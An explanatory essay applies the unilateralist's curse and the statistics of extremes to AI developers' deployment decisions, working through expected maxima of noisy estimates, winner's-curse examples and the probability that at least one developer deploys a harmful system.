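# The most optimistic of many noisy AI risk estimates

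## Why would the most optimistic developer's estimate be the one that counts?

Before an AI developer deploys a new system, it has to judge whether the system will do more good than harm. Nobody can measure that in advance, so the developer has to rely on an estimate, which will have some error. When several developers can build much the same system, each makes its own estimate, with its own error. If any one of them can deploy without the others' consent, deployment depends only on whether the most optimistic developer is satisfied. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can be analysed using the statistics of extremes, which describes how far the largest of several random numbers tends to lie above a typical one.

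Suppose nine developers can each decide independently to build and deploy the same system. Deploying it would be a mistake, because its benefits minus its harms come to −10 on some common scale of value. None of the developers knows this figure, so each runs its own tests to estimate it and deploys if the estimate is above zero. From lowest to highest, the estimates are −25, −19, −16, −13, −10, −7, −4, −1 and +5. Eight developers decline, but the ninth deploys, and everyone bears the net loss of 10.

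The nine developers' average and median estimates are both exactly right, and a vote would have gone eight to one against deployment, but the group's accuracy had no effect on the outcome.

### The model

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model cases like this in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Deploying has a true net value V, which is the same whoever deploys. Each of N developers forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and deploys if its estimate exceeds a threshold. The paper sets the threshold at zero, though a more cautious developer could set it higher. A high value estimate means a low risk estimate, so the most optimistic developer is the one that sees the least danger.

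The errors average zero, so no developer leans towards optimism or pessimism. They are also independent, so one developer guessing too high doesn't make another more or less likely to do the same. They all come from the same distribution, for which Bostrom and colleagues mostly use the normal distribution, or bell curve.

The standard deviation, written σ, measures the width of the bell curve. It is the square root of the average squared error, which is roughly the size of an ordinary mistake. About 68% of draws from a normal distribution fall within one σ of the centre, and about 95% within two. For the nine developers σ was 10, so an estimate of −19 or −1 was not unusual.

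Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a normal distribution comes out at x or lower, where x is measured in units of σ from the centre. Φ(0) is 0.5, because half of all draws fall below the centre, and Φ(1) is about 0.84. In the example, the true value is 10 points below the threshold, which is one σ. A single developer would therefore go ahead wrongly only if its error were above +1σ, which has a chance of 1 − 0.84, or 16%. That chance is tolerable with one developer, but with nine, it is much more likely than not that at least one goes ahead.

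The sorted values of a sample are called its order statistics. With nine estimates, the fifth is the median and the ninth is the maximum. Each order statistic has its own distribution, and the maximum does not follow the bell curve that the individual estimates came from. The numbers in the example are invented, but they match the average positions of nine sorted normal draws, rounded to whole points. A top estimate that is 15 points too high is therefore about what nine developers with a σ of 10 should expect.

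The model assumes that V is the same for every developer, but the same system might do more harm in the hands of a careless developer than a careful one. Developers' errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because developers that rely on the same research will tend to make some of the same mistakes. Real developers have revenue and rivals to think about, while Bostrom and colleagues assume that every agent cares only about the common good. The problem appears even under that assumption, so nine charities with noisy estimates would face it too.

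### How unbiased estimates produce a biased maximum

Even if none of nine estimates is biased upward, the highest of them will nearly always be too high. An example with two developers shows why. Suppose each has an even chance of being one point too high or one point too low, and the four possible combinations are equally likely. In three of them, at least one developer is too high, so the higher estimate is one point too high. In the fourth, both are too low, so the higher estimate is one point too low. The average error of the higher estimate is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, even though each developer's own error averages zero.

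"Unbiased" describes a developer picked before anyone looks at the estimates. Over a thousand decisions, that developer's errors will roughly cancel. But the most optimistic developer is a different one each time, and it is the most optimistic partly or wholly because of its error.

The bias does not depend on the bell curve, or even on independence. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out a proof of a closely related result that takes a couple of lines, and it becomes shorter still when all the estimates concern the same quantity. Call the estimates Y₁ to Y_N. The largest of them is never below Y₁:

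max(Y₁, …, Y_N) ≥ Y₁

The maximum is always at least Y₁, so its average over all possible errors is at least the average of Y₁, which is V because developer 1 is unbiased. The two averages can be equal only if no other developer's estimate ever exceeds developer 1's. Since the same argument applies to every developer, equality would require all the estimates to coincide every time. Any disagreement therefore pushes the average maximum above the true value. Assuming that the errors are normally distributed and independent also lets us calculate the size of the excess, which grows with N, but more and more slowly.

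The highest estimate is too high unless every estimate falls below the truth. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, a textbook section on auctions, calculates that when errors are symmetrical and independent, the highest of five estimates is too high 97% of the time, and the highest of ten 99.9% of the time.

An estimate that is too high does not by itself lead to a wrong decision. If V is −10 and the top estimate is −3, every developer still declines to deploy. If V is above the threshold, the top developer's optimism does no harm, since deployment is the right choice. Bostrom and colleagues point out that good initiatives are quite safe in this set-up, because if one or two agents are too timid, somebody else will act. The arrangement therefore protects well against excessive caution, and nearly all of its errors are deployments that should not have happened.

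Adding developers improves the group's collective knowledge, but it also makes the most optimistic estimate worse, and only that estimate determines whether anyone deploys. The improvement resembles Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, which holds that if independent voters are each right more often than not, their majority becomes more reliable as their number grows. Averages of independent estimates improve similarly, so that the average of nine has a typical error a third as large as that of one. Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem.

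### Oil leases, investment options and hydrogen bombs

Economists first met this effect in auctions, where it is called the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces it to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract of land. The oil under it is worth the same to all of them, but their geologists' estimates differ widely. Even if those estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate will tend to win, so the winner's estimate will tend to be too high.

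Thaler reports an experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson that shows how strong the selection can be. They auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students at Boston University in 48 sealed-bid auctions. The students' average estimate of a jar's value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Because the highest bid won each auction, the winners overpaid by about $2 on average, even though the students had underestimated the value by almost $3 on average.

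The evidence from real oil leases is more contested. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen looked at 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau analysed the same lease sales with a lower discount rate and other assumptions, and concluded that the companies had made money. But they also found that 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids. That fits a milder form of the curse, in which the winner profits, but less than it expected.

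A bidder who understands this can bid below its own estimate, and has a strong reason to, because it loses its own money if it bids too much.

The second setting has a single chooser and many options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider an executive who has estimates of the value of several investments and picks the one with the highest. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen investment will on average turn out worse than its estimate. The disappointment comes from the act of selection. (The names are not always kept apart: Bastani et al. (2026), in *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, follow a literature that calls this a winner's curse as well.)

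Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all with a true value of zero, and independent normal errors with the same σ. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85σ, so the executive should expect to be disappointed by 0.85σ. The expected disappointment is smaller when the true values are spaced apart, at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, because the highest estimate often belongs to an option that is better. When neighbouring options are one σ apart, it is 0.54σ. The article originally gave 0.22σ, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in their *Correction to* the article after a reader noticed a problem.

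| Spacing of true values (Δ, in σ) | Expected disappointment as first printed | Corrected figure | Chance that the chosen option is the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Smith and Winkler say only that their simulation contained an error. The wrong figures seem to be the top estimate minus the true value of the best option, but the definition uses the true value of the option the executive chose. These are the same when all the true values are equal, which would explain why the 0.85 did not change. The original table overstated how much a spread of true values reduces the curse. A moderate spread does reduce it, but halving it takes a spacing of more than one σ.

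The developers' problem differs from the executive's in how much of the highest estimate's lead is error. When the true values of the executive's three options are spaced one σ apart, the highest estimate averages about 1.2σ above the middle option's true value. Roughly 0.7σ of that lead is genuine, since the executive picks the best option 73% of the time, and the other 0.54σ is error. The nine developers are judging one system, so V is the same for all of them, and when one estimate is higher than the others, its whole lead is error. They always face equal true values, which Smith and Winkler describe as "in a sense, the worst possible case".

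The executive's selection is therefore easier to defend than the developers'. If her estimates are all equally noisy and she has no other reason to favour one investment, she still does best by choosing the one with the highest estimate, though she should expect less from it than she estimated. But nobody with nine estimates of the same quantity would keep only the highest. The developers end up with that rule only because no one is choosing among their estimates.

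In this respect the developers are more like the oil companies, which also estimate one common value. Bostrom and colleagues say that the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse have the same basic structure but differ in what the agents want. A bidder wants a purchase that is good for itself, while a unilateralist wants what is good for everyone but misjudges it. In one of their examples, twenty nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for all twenty. When any one party can instead block a project, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome.

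Bostrom and colleagues also give historical examples. Until the late 1970s, they write, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it, believing that nuclear secrecy did more harm than openness would. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether that was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made one in 1859, when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, which many others could have done but had not. These cases show that one party acting alone can decide a matter for everybody, but they don't show that random error explains why it acted when others didn't, because a magazine editor and a government may want different things.

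Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it applies everywhere, because institutions often keep one person's optimism from causing harm. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage, since the later stages exist to catch the bad drugs. The curse matters most where such protection is missing, and he names three areas where it is: small chances of extreme harm, weakly regulated fields, and new technologies. He wrote at the time that future AI falls under all three.

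Ten years later, one developer made a decision of roughly this kind in public. *The Deferral Trap*, an essay on how organisations govern their adoption of AI, recounts that on April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic judged the model too capable at hacking for broad release and instead gave access to selected technology partners, so that defenders could get ahead before equivalent capabilities reached organisations less committed to deploying them responsibly. It was therefore planning for the possibility that another developer would release a similar model. A later developer that did so would not necessarily be making an error, since defenders might have prepared by then and the true value of deploying might have changed.

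## How far off is the most optimistic of N estimates on average?

In the example of nine developers, σ was 10 points and the most optimistic estimate was 15 points too high. The same calculation works for any number of developers and any amount of noise. Each estimate equals V + σX, where X is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is therefore V plus σ times the largest of the N draws. On average it is V + σ·m(N), where m(N) is the average of the largest draw.

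For nine developers, m(N) is 1.485, which accounts for the 15-point excess in the example. This excess doesn't depend on V, so the most optimistic of the nine estimates overrates a disastrous system by as much, on average, as it would a harmless one if the estimates are equally noisy.

### The distribution of the largest error

The largest of N errors is at most x only if all N of them are at most x. Each error, measured in units of σ, meets that condition with probability Φ(x). Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

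P(largest error ≤ x) = Φ(x)^N

With x = 1.5 and N = 9, the chance that all nine errors are at most 1.5σ is 0.933⁹, or about 0.54, so the largest error is above 1.5σ a little less than half the time. The formula also gives the chance that at least one estimate crosses the threshold for action.

To get an average from this distribution, we need its density, meaning the relative likelihood of each value of x. The largest error is x if one developer's error is x and the other N − 1 errors are lower. Any of the N developers can be the one at the top, so the density is N·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(N−1), where φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at x. Weighting each x by its density and adding up gives the expected maximum:

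m(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx, taken over all x

This integral has no simple general formula, but the two smallest cases can be worked out without it. The larger of two numbers is their midpoint plus half the gap between them. The midpoint of two errors averages zero, so m(2) is half the average gap. The difference between two independent standard normal draws is normal with a standard deviation of √2, and its average size is 2/√π, or 1.128, so m(2) is 0.564.

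With three errors, the distance from lowest to highest is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps, so it averages 1.5 × 1.128 = 1.693. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the highest error averages half that distance above zero, or 0.846. This is the 0.85σ in Smith and Winkler's example of three equally good investments.

For larger N, evaluating the integral requires a computer or a table. Rosser's 1951 *Numerical Computation of Low Moments of Order Statistics from a Normal Population* gives the averages for up to 20 draws to about twenty decimal places. It also lists selected values up to N = 1,000, with those above 20 taken from a table L. H. C. Tippett published in 1925. An online essay, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, lists every value up to N = 200, and its values agree with Rosser's.

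| Number of developers (N) | Expected maximum m(N) | Standard deviation of the maximum | Range that holds the maximum 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.83 | −0.76 to 1.95 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 0.67 | 0.12 to 2.32 |
| 9 | 1.485 | 0.60 | 0.57 to 2.53 |
| 12 | 1.629 | 0.57 | 0.77 to 2.63 |
| 20 | 1.867 | 0.53 | 1.08 to 2.80 |
| 50 | 2.249 | 0.46 | 1.57 to 3.08 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 0.43 | 1.89 to 3.28 |
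| 1,000 | 3.241 | 0.35 | 2.75 to 3.88 |

All the figures except N are in units of σ. The ranges come from solving Φ(x)^N = 0.05 and Φ(x)^N = 0.95.

The average excess grows fastest with the first few developers. Going from one developer to five adds 1.16σ, and going from five to fifty adds only another 1.09σ. The tenth developer adds about 0.05σ. A small miscount therefore matters little, since counting nine developers when there are twelve understates the average excess by only 0.14σ.

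The excess is much more sensitive to noise than to the number of developers. Doubling σ doubles the excess for any number of developers, whereas a group of nine would have to grow to about 400 to double it.

The standard deviations in the table come from a formula that Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, fitted to the maximum of normal samples:

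0.5675 − 0.4205 · arctan(0.5556 · (ln ln N − 0.9148))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln ln N means ln(ln N). At N = 10 the formula gives 0.586, so the most optimistic of ten estimates varies by about 0.59σ around its average excess of 1.54σ. As N grows, the largest error gets bigger and varies less.

With nine developers, the error in the highest estimate is still hard to predict. When σ is 10 points, the highest estimate is between 6 and 25 points too high nine times in ten. The distribution has a longer upper tail, so occasional very large errors pull the average slightly above the median of 1.45σ.

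### A bound that holds for every N

The table shows m(N) growing slowly, and a short proof limits how fast it can grow. Call the errors X₁ to X_N, again in units of σ, and call the largest of them M. Pick any positive number t. Then e^(tM) is one of the N numbers e^(tX₁), …, e^(tX_N). They are all positive, so none can be larger than their sum:

e^(tM) ≤ e^(tX₁) + … + e^(tX_N)

Now take the average of both sides over all possible errors. For a standard normal draw, the average of e^(tX) is e^(t²/2), and there are N such terms:

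average of e^(tM) ≤ N · e^(t²/2)

The exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. It means that e^(t·m(N)) is no larger than the left-hand side, and so no larger than N·e^(t²/2) either. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

m(N) ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2

This is true for every positive t, so the best choice is the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. A small t makes the first term large and a large t makes the second term large. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at t = √(2 ln N), and the result is:

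m(N) ≤ √(2 ln N)

The proof appears in this form in an appendix to *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025). It doesn't assume that developers' errors are independent, so the bound also holds when they are correlated.

The nine example estimates show that the first step of the proof is loose. In units of σ, their errors run from −1.5 to +1.5. With t = √(2 ln 9), or 2.10, the highest error contributes about 23 to the sum of exponentials, and the other eight together contribute about 14. The first step uses the full sum of 37, although the maximum accounts for only 23 of it.

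The second step loosens the bound more. The sum averages 81 over all possible errors because errors of 3σ, though rare, each contribute more than 500. The final bound for nine developers is (ln 81)/2.10 = 2.10, while the true average is 1.485.

### Why √(2 ln N) is the right growth rate but a poor estimate

m(N) does grow like √(2 ln N), but the proof doesn't establish this, because an upper bound can be far too high. To show the growth rate, we can use the level L that each error has a 1 in N chance of exceeding. This is L = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, takes a probability and returns the matching point on the bell curve. For N = 9, L is 1.22. On average, one of the N errors lies above L, and the chance that at least one does is always above 63%, so the largest error is usually above L.

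Finding L requires a formula for the area under the bell curve's upper tail. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives two limits for the area above x:

(1/x − 1/x³) · φ(x) ≤ 1 − Φ(x) ≤ φ(x)/x

For large x the two limits nearly coincide, so φ(L)/L is close to 1/N. Writing out φ, taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

L² ≈ 2 ln N − ln(L²) − ln(2π)

As N grows, the first term on the right outgrows the other two, and the ratio of L to √(2 ln N) approaches 1. The square root appears because the bell curve's height is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so making a draw N times rarer adds ln N to x²/2 rather than to x.

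m(N) has also been proven to be at least √(ln N)/√(π ln 2), or about 0.68·√(ln N), a result that *Representative Action Selection* credits to Kamath (2015). This lower bound is exact for two developers. The upper bound is about 1.41·√(ln N), so m(N) must grow at the rate of √(ln N).

However, the convergence is very slow. At N = 9 the upper bound is 41% above the true average, and at N = 1,000 it is still 15% above. The terms that are negligible for enormous N are a large part of L² for small N.

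Statisticians nevertheless often use √(2 ln N) as if it were the expected maximum. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, urge them to stop "unless n is fantastically large". They calculate that even for a billion draws, the formula gives 6.44, while the true value is 6.09.

They also show that this mistake can lead researchers to miss real signals. A standard method for finding weak signals among many noisy measurements ignores everything below √(2 ln N) as possible noise. In a simulation with 10,000 measurements and 60 real signals, the method found about 6 of the signals on average with that cutoff. With cutoffs based on better approximations, it found up to about 14, but also produced more false alarms.

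For developers, the same shortcut would exaggerate the problem. When σ is 10, it would put the most optimistic of nine estimates 21 points too high instead of 15.

### The Gumbel limit

A more accurate formula comes from the shape of the maximum's distribution when N is large. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent draws tend towards a bell curve. Nobel sets out a similar theorem for maxima. If the maximum's distribution approaches a limiting shape after suitable shifting and stretching, that shape belongs to one of three families. Heavy-tailed distributions lead to one family, and distributions with a hard upper limit lead to another. Normal draws lead to the third, the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value of at most x is exp(−e^(−x)).

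The reason lies in how quickly the bell curve falls just above L. Moving up from L by a small step s multiplies the curve's height by e^(−Ls − s²/2). If s is small enough to ignore s²/2, each further step of 1/L makes a draw about e times rarer. The average number of errors above L + x/L is then about e^(−x), since it was 1 at L itself. When N is large and the errors are independent, the chance that none lies above a level is e raised to minus the average number above it. This gives:

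P(largest error ≤ L + x/L) ≈ exp(−e^(−x))

A Gumbel variable has an average of γ, Euler's constant, which is about 0.577. The expected maximum should therefore be about L + γ/L. Replacing L with its large-N approximation turns this into a formula that needs only logarithms:

m(N) ≈ √(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) / (2√(2 ln N))

*On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, uses this formula and credits it to the statistician Harald Cramér. At N = 9 the correction lowers the result from 2.096 to 1.580, a reduction of 0.516, which cuts the overestimate from 41% to 6%.

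Most of the remaining error comes from using a large-N approximation when N is only 9. The derivation ignores the term s²/2, which equals x²/(2L²) for a step s = x/L. Since L² grows roughly like 2 ln N, this term shrinks only like 1/ln N, and halving it requires squaring N. The statisticians Fisher and Tippett remarked on the "extreme slowness" of the convergence when they first studied the limit in 1928.

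In 1979, Peter Hall proved bounds on how quickly the distribution of the maximum approaches the Gumbel distribution as N grows. The largest gap between their cumulative probabilities at any x is less than 3/ln N, and no way of shifting and stretching the maximum can make the gap shrink faster than 1/ln N.

Hall's bound of 3/ln N has no practical use for small groups. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013) point out in *On the norming constants for normal maxima* that it is more than 1 for N up to 20, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. They lower the bound to 1/ln N for N of at least 5 by shifting the maximum by the exact L and scaling it with a slightly different unit, L/(1 + L²) instead of 1/L.

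Their numerical results show a larger improvement than the bound suggests. At N = 10 the actual gap is about 15 percentage points with Hall's constants and about 2 with theirs. At N = 1,000 the gaps are about 5 and 1.5 points. Their constants also give a good estimate of the average, L + γL/(1 + L²), which is 1.504 at N = 9, or about 1% too high.

*Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) finds the exact rate at which the gap closes. With Hall's constants, the gap approaches about 0.33/ln N, in line with the numerical results. With the usual textbook constants, which also produce the correction formula above, it approaches (ln ln N)²/(16e ln N). Because (ln ln N)² grows without limit, the textbook constants eventually give a larger gap than Hall's. At N = 1,000 the textbook constants' largest gap is still slightly smaller, about 4.8 percentage points against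 5.3, but at N = 1,000,000 it is larger, about 3.1 against 2.6.

### Formulas that work for a handful of developers

None of this slowness affects Φ(x)^N itself, which is exact for every N. Someone who wants the average for nine developers can look it up or integrate numerically. For a quick calculation, the most convenient formula is one that the statistician Gunnar Blom published in 1958:

m(N) ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25))

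For nine developers, the fraction is 8.625/9.25, or 0.932. That fraction of the bell curve lies below 1.494, which is 0.6% above the true value of 1.485.

| N | True m(N) | √(2 ln N) | Error of √(2 ln N) | Corrected formula | Blom's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.177 | +109% | 0.748 | 0.589 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 1.794 | +54% | 1.278 | 1.180 |
| 9 | 1.485 | 2.096 | +41% | 1.580 | 1.494 |
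| 12 | 1.629 | 2.229 | +37% | 1.716 | 1.635 |
| 20 | 1.867 | 2.448 | +31% | 1.942 | 1.868 |
| 50 | 2.249 | 2.797 | +24% | 2.307 | 2.243 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 3.035 | +21% | 2.556 | 2.499 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 3.717 | +15% | 3.272 | 3.227 |

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares Blom's formula with several alternatives. Elfving's formula replaces 0.375 with π/8 and adjusts the denominator to match. It is more accurate than Blom's from about N = 48 upwards, but less accurate below that.

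Another approximation, by Chen and Tyler, is Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/N)). The maximum stays below this value 52.64% of the time, so the formula places its average just above its median. At N = 9 the formula gives 1.485, which is correct to three decimals, but for samples in the hundreds it is about 0.02 too low.

DasGupta and colleagues recommend Φ⁻¹(1 − e^(−γ)/N), which is excellent for very large N. It gives 3.86 for 10,000 draws, where the true value is 3.85, but for nine draws it gives 1.535, which is further off than Blom's formula. Balakrishnan and colleagues offer the formula (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴ for anything from two draws to a hundred million, and it gives 1.490 for nine.

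m(N) has so many good approximations that calculating it adds almost nothing to the uncertainty about real developers. A 1% error in m(N) has the same effect as a 1% error in σ, and nobody knows σ that precisely.

### How much depends on the bell curve

The growth rate of √(2 ln N) comes from the normal distribution's very thin tails. Under other distributions, the level that one draw in N exceeds can rise much faster. It grows like ln N if the chance of an error above x falls like e^(−x), and in proportion to N if the chance falls only like 1/x. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case. It looks like a bell curve but has tails of the second kind, which are so heavy that it has no average or standard deviation. DasGupta and colleagues therefore use the median of the maximum, which is close to N/(π ln 2), or 0.46N, when N is large. With ten times as many developers, the median largest error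 would then be about ten times as big.

Less extreme distributions can also produce very large maxima. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normal, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. In simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the largest of 10,000 standard normal draws averaged 3.85, while the largest of 10,000 lognormal draws averaged 49.7. Part of that difference comes from scale, because these lognormal draws have an average of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 2.16. But the lognormal maximum is still about 22 standard deviations above the average, compared with fewer than 4 for the normal.

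Ten thousand is far more than the number of AI developers, and with small groups the shape matters much less. There is a firm limit on the expected maximum of N independent errors that share any one distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. To derive it, let x(u) be the error that a fraction u of all errors fall below. The largest of N errors has an average of ∫ x(u)·N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1. Because the errors average zero, subtracting 1 from the weight N·u^(N−1) changes nothing. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then says that the integral is at most σ times the square root of the average squared weight:

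expected maximum ≤ σ · √(∫ (N·u^(N−1) − 1)² du) = σ · (N − 1)/√(2N − 1)

Gumbel, and separately Hartley and David, published this result in 1954. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compares it with the normal case. The worst possible shape raises the expected maximum by only 2.3% for two draws and 14.6% for five. For two draws, the worst shape is the uniform distribution, in which every error between two limits is equally likely, and not a heavy-tailed one.

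With nine developers, the limit is 8/√17, or 1.94σ, which is 31% above the normal figure of 1.485σ. The limit grows roughly like √(N/2), so the possible difference widens quickly. With a hundred developers, the limit is 7.0σ, against 2.5σ for normal errors. For about ten developers with a known σ, assuming a bell curve can understate the average excess by at most about a quarter. But the limit applies only to the average, and it constrains the frequency of extreme errors much less.

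## How likely is it that at least one estimate crosses the line for action?

An overestimate does harm only if it pushes a developer over its threshold for action. The chance of this depends on the gap g, the distance from the true value up to the threshold in units of σ. In the example of nine developers, the true value was −10, the threshold was zero and σ was 10, so g is 1.

With a threshold of T, a developer goes ahead when V + σX is above T, which happens when its error X is above (T − V)/σ. That fraction is g, so nobody deploys the system if the largest of the N errors is at most g. The earlier formula for the largest error puts the chance of that at Φ(g)^N, and the chance that at least one developer crosses the line is the rest:

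crossing probability = 1 − Φ(g)^N

For the nine developers in the example, the crossing probability is 1 − 0.841⁹, or 78.9%.

| N | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 | Gap with even odds of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 12.9% | 4.5% | 0.3% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 29.2% | 10.9% | 0.7% | 1.13 |
| 9 | 96.4% | 78.9% | 46.3% | 18.7% | 1.2% | 1.45 |
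| 12 | 98.8% | 87.4% | 56.4% | 24.1% | 1.6% | 1.59 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 74.9% | 36.9% | 2.7% | 1.82 |
| 50 | >99.9% | >99.9% | 96.8% | 68.4% | 6.5% | 2.20 |

### Checking the figures in the 2016 paper

Bostrom and colleagues give the same formula for any distribution of errors, with the threshold at zero, and apply it to normal errors with a σ of 1. They plot the probability for five agents and note that it reaches 50% near a true value of −1. They have rounded this value, since the probability is 57.8% at −1 and 50% at −1.13.

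They also write that when the true value is −1, the probability grows quickly with the number of agents, "passing 50% for just four agents". The probability with four agents is actually 49.9%, so it takes five to pass 50%. The difference is too small to see on their graph and does not affect their argument.

Their remark that someone will nearly always undertake a mildly negative initiative is also correct, if "mildly negative" means quite close to zero. With five agents, the probability that at least one acts is 84% at a true value of −0.5 and 92% at −0.25.

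The paper's claim that good initiatives are safe can be checked in the same way. A system whose true value is above the threshold goes undeployed only if every developer underestimates it by enough. If the system is one σ above the threshold, each developer has a 15.9% chance of doing so, and the chance that all five do is 0.159⁵, or about 1 in 10,000. Each developer is equally likely to wrongly deploy a system one σ below the threshold, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 57.8%, more than 5,000 times as high.

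Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier working-paper version of the article, also multiply the true value by the probability of deployment to get the expected result. Applied to nine developers with a σ of 10 and a threshold of zero, this shows which systems cost the most on average:

| True value of the system | Chance that someone deploys it | Expected loss |
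|---|---|---|
| −5 | 96.4% | 4.8 |
| −10 | 78.9% | 7.9 |
| −20 | 18.7% | 3.7 |
| −30 | 1.2% | 0.4 |

The expected loss peaks at about 8 points, for systems worth around −11. Slightly harmful systems do little damage even though someone almost always deploys them, and very harmful ones are usually so obviously bad that all nine decline.

That reassurance about very harmful systems depends on σ staying the same. If the worst systems are also the hardest to assess, their gap may be no larger than that of milder ones. For example, a system worth −100 with a σ of 50 has a gap of 2, the same as a system worth −20 with a σ of 10. The expected loss from the more harmful system is 19 points.

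### The gap at which a crossing becomes a coin toss

Setting the crossing probability to one half and solving for the gap gives the last column of the first table:

Φ(g)^N = 1/2, so g = Φ⁻¹(2^(−1/N))

This is also the median of the largest error, because a crossing occurs exactly when the largest error is above g, and the largest error exceeds its median half the time. Statisticians use the same expression when they check whether data follow a bell curve. *Normal Probability Plot*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, explains that they plot each sorted observation against the median of the corresponding normal order statistic. For the largest of n observations, that median is Φ⁻¹(0.5^(1/n)).

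The even-odds gap is how far below the threshold a system has to be before a group turns it down more often than not. For a single developer the gap is zero, since it declines any system below its threshold more often than it accepts. With nine developers, at least one will deploy the system more often than not unless it is at least 1.45σ below the threshold. If σ is 10 and the threshold is zero, this means that systems with a true value between 0 and −14.5 will be deployed more often than not.

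For two or more developers, the even-odds gap is always slightly below the expected maximum. A gap larger than both can still be unsafe. With nine developers, the expected maximum is 1.485, but the largest error varies enough to exceed a gap of 2 nearly one time in five. Reducing the crossing probability to 5% would require a gap of 2.53, the top of the range given earlier for nine developers.

### Does somebody always cross eventually?

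In an endnote, Bostrom and colleagues state a theorem that the probability of at least one agent wrongly going ahead rises towards 1 as the number of agents grows. The exception is when errors have an upper limit and the true value is further below the threshold than that limit.

Let F be the chance that one agent's error is too small to carry it over the line. The probability that at least one of N agents crosses is then 1 − F^N. If F is 1, this probability is zero for every N. If F is less than 1, the probability rises towards 1 as N grows, because F^N shrinks towards zero.

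Limited errors prevent a crossing only if the gap between the system's true value and the line for action is larger than the limit. Suppose the errors are uniform, with every value between two limits equally likely. If σ is 10, the limits are −17.3 and +17.3. No developer would deploy a system worth −20, however many developers there were. With a system worth −10, at least one of nine developers would cross the line 88% of the time, which is more often than with normal errors.

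Normal errors have no upper limit, so the theorem applies to them at any gap. But a crossing becomes more likely than not only with at least 5 developers when the gap is 1, 31 when it is 2, 514 when it is 3 and about 22,000 when it is 4. In an industry with a handful of developers, the theorem therefore matters mainly when the gap is small.

A large forecasting study shows what can happen when the group really is large. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, analysed forecasts that 2,365 people made on 166 yes-or-no questions about world events. Each question drew at least 212 forecasters. Every one of the 166 questions received at least one forecast of 0% and at least one of 100%, so on every question somebody was at some point certain, or nearly so, of the wrong answer. (Forecasters answered in whole percentages, so a 0% may have meant a very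 small chance.)

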